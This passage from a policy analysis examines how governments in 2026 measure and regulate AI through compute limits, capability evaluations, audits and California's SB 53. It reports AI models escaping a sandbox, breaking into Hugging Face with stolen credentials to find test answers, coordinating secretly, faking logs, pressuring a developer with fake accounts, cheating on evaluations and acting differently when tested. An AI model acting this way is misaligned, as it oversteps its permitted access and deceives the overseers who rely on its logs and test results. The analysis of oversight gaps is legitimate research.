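All three depend on inspection methods that rival states can't yet rely on. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most, including meters on chips and mathematical proof of what a company trained, are the least developed. He argues that these methods don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, as in nuclear inspection. Two governments that wanted an agreement within weeks could exchange lists of data centres, visit them and compare their electricity use with the declared number of chips. They could probably verify large stocks of hardware that way, but not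 a limit on FLOP per training run.

### Dividing up the compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen in November 2026, proposes limiting the share of its compute that a company devotes to making AI more capable. The company could keep all its chips and use more of them to serve customers. In one of the paper's examples, the limit reduces work on capabilities from 66 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent.

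For every job, the company would log how many hours it ran on GPUs (the chips most AI systems run on), the kind of chip, who started it and, for research, the code and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. Staff and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company might publish each category's share of the total hours every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

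Regulators can calculate total computing use from records. Chips have serial numbers and clusters record what they run, so if hours are missing from the log, the declared work should fall short of what that number of chips could have done. The conversion between kinds of chip is debatable, because one chip may be twice as fast as another at training but only slightly faster at answering users. A published conversion rate would at least apply to everybody.

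Sorting the jobs is much harder. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes a model safer. They concede that "it's hard to give a crisp definition". Suppose a company uses 30 million GPU-hours in two weeks, of which 5.4 million are plainly capabilities work and 21.6 million plainly are not. The other 3 million went into training a model to follow instructions more reliably, which makes it both safer and more useful. The company's share of capabilities work is:

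- with the disputed hours: 8.4 / 30 = 28 per cent
- without them: 5.4 / 30 = 18 per cent

Whether the company broke a 20 per cent limit or stayed well within it depends on the definition, although nobody disputes the GPU-hours. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition it broke the limit, and the easiest way to comply might be to drop the instruction research. A narrower definition would spare that research but give every team a reason to describe its work as safety. Dean and Larsen expect some of this relabelling to happen without deliberate lying.

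A limit set as a share of computing also rises with the total. A company that doubles its chips can double its capabilities research and still report the same 20 per cent. If the purpose is to slow progress, the rule would also need a ceiling in GPU-hours, which better algorithms would make less effective, as they do a training threshold.

To discourage misreporting, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category really belonged to capabilities work, the chance that the sample includes at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If the share were 2 per cent, the chance would be about 45 per cent. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing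 could hold the error to about 6 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise a misfiled project from its description, and an honest description of the instruction research would fit either category.

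## Why alignment and deployment context are hard to measure

An auditor can learn from a company's job log how the company used its chips, but not how the resulting model will behave or what customers will let it do. This supports the argument's third premise, that officials can count chips, FLOP and models, but not alignment or deployment context.

Many published tests of AI measure capability, which is what a system can do. They don't measure alignment, which concerns what the system tends to do, or deployment context, which concerns what its setting lets it do. Suppose a bank uses a model to pay its customers' invoices. Capability determines whether the model could work out how to take money from the wrong account, and alignment determines whether it would try. The deployment context determines whether the bank's software would let the payment through and whether a clerk would notice.

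Capability, alignment and deployment context can be hard to separate even after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to it. The models plainly had the capability, and the immediate fault was in the deployment context. But a count of break-ins cannot show whether a well-aligned model should have realised that the systems were real and stopped.

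### Capability in working hours

Testers can measure capability, but it takes them time and money. The best-known measure comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers find this point by fitting a logistic curve. If t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

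chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

A hypothetical model with a horizon of 24 hours and b = 1 should succeed 80 per cent of the time on six-hour tasks, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. A regulator may care more about the 15-minute figure than the 24-hour one. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

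METR published its latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). As Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In March 2025, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour. The length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

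That trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours might be anything from about 17 to 92. Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

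An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and people check the suspicious runs for cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating, so a judgement about the model's conduct affected a figure meant to measure its capability.

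Evaluators also run out of suitable tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. By May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks take a lot of labor to calibrate. If two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, they work 3,200 hours in total. According to Faisal, most of the human completion times in the November update were estimates.

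Work that needs judgement is even harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar" on that task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few such tasks to fit a reliable trend.

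A model's measured capability also depends on the work people give it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, models handled real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart implied roughly nine hours and six hours respectively. Those extrapolations are not METR's own measurements, so the comparison doesn't show that METR measured badly, but it does suggest that a score on tidy, self-contained tasks is a poor guide to how long a job the same model can finish in an office.

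An official could still use such scores to rank models, provided that somebody had started the tests before the emergency.

### No equivalent unit for conduct

Nobody has found a measure of alignment comparable to working hours. The obvious candidate is the rate of misconduct, but that rate depends on what testers count as misconduct and where they look for it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer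 into approving malicious code.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or logs of test runs, in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the four break-ins. The fourth was in a batch that this search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

| Search | Cases found | Runs or transcripts | Share |
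|---|---|---|---|
| UK test of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,000 | 0.002% |
| Anthropic's widest search | 4 | 481 million | 0.0000008% |

The highest share is about 25 million times the lowest, even though all the counts are correct. The UK test gave one model an opportunity to misbehave, while most of the 481 million transcripts probably contained no such opportunity. The definitions also differ, since an unsanctioned action need not be a break-in. An official who wanted to set a maximum rate of misconduct would first have to decide which situations and actions to count, and then how to weigh lies to customers against break-ins.

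Anthropic states its overall assessment in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and supports this with claims it grades "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". In August the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Two careful readers could agree on all the evidence and still choose different words.

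The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the underlying science is immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

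### Conduct under observation

A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in comparable tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why. Better training might explain the improvement, and so might the models' awareness of being tested.

Anthropic lists the problem among the limitations of its August risk report and warns that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

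A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise. To find out, testers would compare its behaviour in cases where it was suspicious with its behaviour in cases where it wasn't. Suppose a model wrote that it suspected a test in 450 of 500 cases. That would leave only 50 cases in the second group, and if the model misbehaved in 2 per cent of those, testers would expect to see one example. They might also put some cases in the wrong group, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

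### Failures too rare to see

Some failures would matter even if they were very rare. Suppose that each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a tester to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 0.05, which requires:

n ≈ 3 / p

It takes about 300 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100, and about 3 million to rule out one in a million. A system that handled 10 million tasks a day would still fail about ten times a day at a rate of one in a million. For the UK institute, 43 runs were enough to reveal conduct that occurred in about a fifth of them. If the conduct had occurred once in 1,000 runs, 43 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of revealing it.

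Testers can find rare failures sooner by building situations likely to provoke them. They learn that a failure is possible, but they can't tell from the result how often it happens in ordinary use, because ordinary users don't try to provoke the model the same way.

### METR's second opinion

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows what outside experts can conclude despite these obstacles. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was also that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"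 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This supports premise 3 fairly strongly. METR fell back on capability, the property it can measure best, to reach a conclusion about harm from misalignment. Such reassurance also stops being valid as models improve, and their time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months by METR's own figures.

The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that METR saw. Those examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a government that had read only the public version would have been too optimistic. METR's view was also limited. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described the exercise as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

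### What the setting changes

Deployment context is hard to measure because small differences in a setting can change how the same model behaves. A hospital can list the AI systems it uses and what each is allowed to do, but that list may not capture these differences.

The UK test of Mythos 5 depended on two such details. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was then standard in its hacking tests but no longer is, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models such as Fable 5 were off. Without internet access, the model could not have pressured a real developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that risk comes from interactions between software, hardware and a company's governance practices, and that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it.

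A register of models would contain the same entry for Mythos 5 whether its safeguards were on or off. It also wouldn't record whether a customer ran one agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks) or a team of twelve, or whether anybody checked the agents' work. Inspectors could easily ask about these arrangements. But if a rule required every team of agents to have a human supervisor, a company could give an employee the title without giving them time to do the job.

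The number of settings also makes measurement hard. If 2,000 hospitals each use a model in 20 ways, an inspector has 40,000 settings to examine, and many will change before the inspection ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust their models and software, and as people change how they use them. Even the people running a system can be wrong about its setting, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed.

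### Unmeasured is not unmeasurable

One could object that alignment and deployment context are hard to measure because the science is young. Nobody had published a time horizon until March 2025, yet within two years the measure had become a standard reference in debates about AI. Better methods have also solved problems that resemble those of alignment. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it, but researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor models during real work.

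The objection is right about deployment context, large parts of which remain unmeasured mainly because nobody has required companies to keep the records. It is less convincing about alignment. A model that solves a problem without cheating has shown that it can, whereas good behaviour in one setting does not establish how the model will behave in another. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions because researchers already knew how to measure nitrogen oxides. Monitoring real use would reduce the problem of models that recognise a test, but researchers would still lack an agreed unit of misconduct.

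Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that nobody could ever measure these properties. But it holds for an official in 2026 who has to act within days and can get a figure for chips much faster than one for conduct.

### What audits make visible

Governments have so far tried to close this gap with audits, incident reports and safety frameworks. All three are forms of legibility, since they turn a company's internal conduct into records that outsiders can read.

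Six large American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and some evaluators have already worked inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. They say the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. A register that recorded only whether a company had passed an audit would not show which level of assurance the audit provided.

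The accounting scholar Michael Power described a more general danger in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British institutions in the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that auditors who cannot easily judge the work itself tend to check the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations then change their work to make it easier to audit, much as Scott's foresters planted trees to suit their tables. A completed audit may reassure people without giving them much information.

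At an AI company, an auditor could confirm that software scans every agent's actions and that staff review each warning within a day. Both could be true even if the software misses most misconduct. A better audit would plant known examples of misconduct and count how many the software catches. A result such as 130 out of 200 would be useful, at least until the company tuned the software to the kind of examples that auditors plant.

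Auditors also need the power to insist on access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could withdraw its authority at will. The last point is the most serious. The examiners behind the 2009 bank stress test, by contrast, had a legal right to see the loan books. But legal access isn't enough, as supervisors' slow response to Silicon Valley Bank's problems showed.

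Incident reports describe real events, where a model's suspicion of being tested matters less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm after release, because even a perfectly designed safety policy would not prevent every serious failure. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) likewise stresses that policymakers need factual information about what people have observed AI systems do.

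The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A company that had looked less carefully would have reported three, or none. If regulators punished companies based on how many incidents they reported, they would discourage companies from looking for them.

In a safety framework, a developer states which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a given threshold. Officials can check whether a developer has published a framework and kept to it, but the developer sets the thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold as knowledge improves, but an official who only checks compliance would not learn whether the new threshold is safer.

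### Evaluators and villagers

People who have spent months testing models know things that the scores don't show. They may recognise an evasive answer that no written criterion covers, or sense that a good result came too easily. This looks like what Scott calls mētis, practical knowledge gained by doing. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* described evidence that had several plausible interpretations and left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers very uncertain. Conclusions from such evidence depend partly on the judgement of the people who have seen it.

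But most of what the public could not learn from that assessment was secret rather than hard to put into words. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. A government could obtain such evidence by requiring companies to show it to cleared officials, but no such order would have captured what Scott's villagers knew about their woods. Cotra argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. A legal right of access would remove some of the opacity that companies create by redacting.

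Evaluators also have much less experience of their subject than villagers had of theirs. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested its capabilities on five tasks. According to its summary, METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. Developers replace models within months. Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes in capability and behavior with scale among its limitations, so experience with one model may mislead a tester about the next.

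For deployment context, the people who work alongside the systems are the closest equivalent to the villagers. A nurse may know which warnings her colleagues dismiss without reading and which tasks they hand to a model when the ward is short-staffed. METR's evaluators, working inside an AI company, would not see this. A reporting system open to users as well as developers would collect some of this knowledge, though mostly after something had gone wrong.

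## What governments relied on in the AI emergencies of 2026

American officials faced two AI emergencies in 2026 without an agreed measure of how models behave. In June the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two of its models. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and California officials decided that the state's new AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. If premise 2 is right, we would expect both governments to have turned to chips, FLOP or numbers of models. We would also expect laws already built on such figures to have failed to deal with the danger if premise 4 is right.

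### Two models withdrawn

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but calls the result a licensing system in practice.

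Outsiders cannot tell what test, if any, officials applied to these models. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A benchmark score or compute figure may have influenced the decision in private, but officials did not need a number to identify the models because they could name them.

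This fits Posner and Vermeule's account of crises but conflicts with the general form of premise 2. It is compatible with the narrower version, in which officials use the powers they already have and turn to numbers only when they face too many parties or unknown ones. Here officials were dealing with two models from one well-known company. The same department began its AI chip controls in 2022 in much the same way, with letters about named products. A compute threshold would have been less precise because it would also have applied to any other company's model above the threshold.

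Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the federal government to lead whenever AI raises serious national-security concerns, and they cite its response to Anthropic's Mythos model. Federal officials can act fast, but neither withdrawing a model nor early access to it controls what a developer does with it in its own laboratory. Withdrawal only keeps customers from using the model, and early access begins only when a company is preparing a release.

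In September the government turned to a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies and President Trump signed on the 29th. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, calls the president's framework "self-regulatory".

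The auditor deadline applies to six named companies, whatever the size of their models. It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but much harder to check whether the auditor has found anything useful. Some auditors may also start work before they have the minimum standards to audit against. Hiring an auditor is therefore a non-numerical proxy for being well supervised.

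### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet except for one internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

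Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The request to limit GPT-5.6's release had concerned public access, but the danger came from an internal test.

In late August, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the episode. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs. The damage was small by comparison. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face, and that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to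 the state's later lawsuit.

### Why the law did not apply

California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He could have meant any of several thresholds, and published explanations differ.

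The compute threshold is one candidate. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them. If both of OpenAI's models were below the threshold, OpenAI would have had no duty to report them, however much harm they did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local interpreted "thresholds" as the seriousness of the threat. If she meant compute, her remark conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that xAI's Grok-3 had crossed 10^26 FLOP seven months before the law passed.

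Leading developers mostly keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't rule out this explanation. But the state's own account points to the kind of incident rather than the size of the model. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

The text of SB 53 does not support other accounts' suggestion that the law missed the incident because OpenAI was still testing the models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation, which implies that it does not cover them now. But the reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", whether or not the developer has released them, and the state's reporting form must include whether an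 incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Release matters for a separate duty to publish a transparency report when a developer makes a new model available. A half-trained model might fall outside the law, but because it had not yet used 10^26 operations rather than because it was unreleased.

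That leaves the definition of an incident. An analysis by the California Assembly gives the same definition as the unofficial copy, with four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
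- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It lists the conduct that could lead to such an incident, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face incident matched both descriptions, but nobody was hurt and the cost was evidently far below $1 billion. An unsupervised attack that cost its victim $900 million would also fall below the damage threshold.

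Only the fourth kind could have covered the incident. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion. KQED had read the exclusion more broadly and thought it expressly covered the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They expected the requirement of a "materially increased catastrophic risk" to be the hardest to satisfy, given how little damage the models had done.

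When Snow testified, METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their findings about faked logs and secret messages. Those findings make deception much easier to establish. They arguably also strengthen the case on catastrophic risk, since hundreds of agents that coordinate in secret could do more harm next time. A different official might reasonably have decided that the incident was reportable. The best-supported conclusion is that the definition of harm excluded the incident from three of the four categories, and officials used their judgement on the fourth.

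### What this means for premise 4

SB 53 failed to bring an important warning to the state's attention, but the evidence doesn't show that the compute threshold caused the failure. If OpenAI's models were above the threshold, it worked as the first filter Heim and Koessler wanted, because it picked out a company worth watching. The duties that followed were too narrow, and a law with the same list of incidents would have missed the break-in even if it had measured capability perfectly.

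The list is somewhat like the forester's yield tables. It uses deaths, injuries and dollars, which are easy to verify, as proxies for how dangerous a model's behaviour was, which is harder to judge. These proxies work badly for near misses. An aviation authority that asked only about crashes would not hear about two airliners that passed within metres of each other. Arnold and Llerena similarly complain that a government would want such information before mass harm occurs, and that the law expects people to know how serious an incident was before anybody has investigated it.

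SB 53 went through the ordinary legislative process, so haste does not explain the choice. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments limited certain categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm". New York and Illinois then adopted the same definition, so all three states have the same gap.

The law requires the California Department of Technology to consider each year whether to update its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, all of which depend on compute or revenue. The list omits the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that mattered in July. The department must also consider whether a test is simple, whether developers can apply it before training begins, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good reasons to favour a FLOP count, and they push the review towards measures that are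 easy to administer. Public comments closed on 1 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Legislators knew that the compute threshold might miss some risks. They acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, writing that it "could give the public a false sense of security" by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models.

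Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He is not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible. SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as the later bill but would have imposed more duties on companies above it, including yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

The state might not have learned much from a mandatory report, because the law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The timing could have mattered more. OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. If officials had treated that activity as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state within 15 days. That would have been by mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face announced the attack.

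Defenders of SB 53 describe it as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how officials will sort information about incidents. The law's evidence-gathering purpose is a fair reason not to judge it as though it were meant to prevent break-ins. But SB 53 did not require OpenAI to provide any evidence about this break-in, even though collecting evidence was the law's main purpose.

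### From a lawsuit to a compute cap

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face break-in well, but a definition modelled on the last incident can easily miss a slightly different one. The proposal might not cover a case OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model escaped its sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub, because a post need not expose confidential information.

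Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September directing state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order imposed nothing directly on AI companies. According to the Governor of California, it also convened a group of experts and directed agencies to speed up implementation of two newly signed laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors.

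The attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old legal concept that covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither depends on compute, so Bonta could pursue conduct that SB 53 had missed. A company spokesperson said the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

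Broad standards do not remove the need to count. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead decided that the company had misled a million customers and counted each one, the total would be $5 billion. The law leaves the choice of unit to a judge, and that choice changes the total more than 10,000-fold. The suit also came four months after the incident, and a final ruling could take years.

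Two days later the state published the recommendations Newsom had ordered. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The governor's summary gives no compute threshold for any of these measures. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office.

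In December, a California bill revived the idea of a numerical limit. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* announced the bill, which he and Bonta introduced on the 7th to keep safety in step with AI's capabilities. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), their Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit the share of computing power that leading developers may spend on self-improvement, an approach close to the one Dean and Larsen had proposed a month earlier. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between safety and capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and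 the waiting period every quarter.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI instead of a cap. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the package contains more than one bill. A cap of zero would also amount to a moratorium.

The percentage depends on the definition of self-improvement. If the bill followed the governor's wording, "without human input", a company could have an employee click to approve each step and report a share of zero. A broader definition might cover an engineer who asks a model to find a bug in training software. Evaluators would have the same trouble sorting jobs as they would under Dean and Larsen's plan.

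A waiting period avoids that calculation, but someone has to decide what counts as a new model. Suppose a company can train a more capable successor every 30 days. If it had to wait 60 days before using each one to train the next, it would produce about four generations a year instead of twelve. But the rule would not slow the company at all if it could pass off each successor as an update to the same model.

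Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a ranking adjusts as the industry changes and always gives inspectors five companies to visit. But it would exempt the sixth-fastest company, even if it were nearly as advanced as the fifth. Someone would also have to determine which companies were fastest, perhaps by judging their models' capabilities, adding up their chips or simply naming the obvious candidates.

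### A ban on traits

Some members of Congress wanted to regulate AI systems by their traits rather than their size. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

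A list of traits comes closer to what worries people than a FLOP count does, and a developer could not escape it by training a dangerous system more efficiently. But officials would need to know whether a given system has the trait, which brings back the problems of testing. Suppose a law listed the ability to deceive an operator. Many ordinary chatbots can write a convincing lie on request, so a literal reading would ban them. Under a narrower reading, limited to systems that deceive without being asked, testers would have to establish a tendency that a model might not show when it detects signs of a test.

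*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason, criticizes the bill as too broad. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he wants a federal institute to regulate a specific method, reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI incident. Inspectors could probably tell whether a company uses reinforcement learning, but all the leading developers use it, for harmless purposes as well as risky ones.

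### The measures side by side

The table's column on countable or judged measures refers to the coverage trigger, the test that decides who or what a measure applies to. The last column lists the duties that follow.

| Measure | Date | Status | Coverage trigger | Countable or judged | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | Law in force | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Countable | Report critical safety incidents, among other duties |
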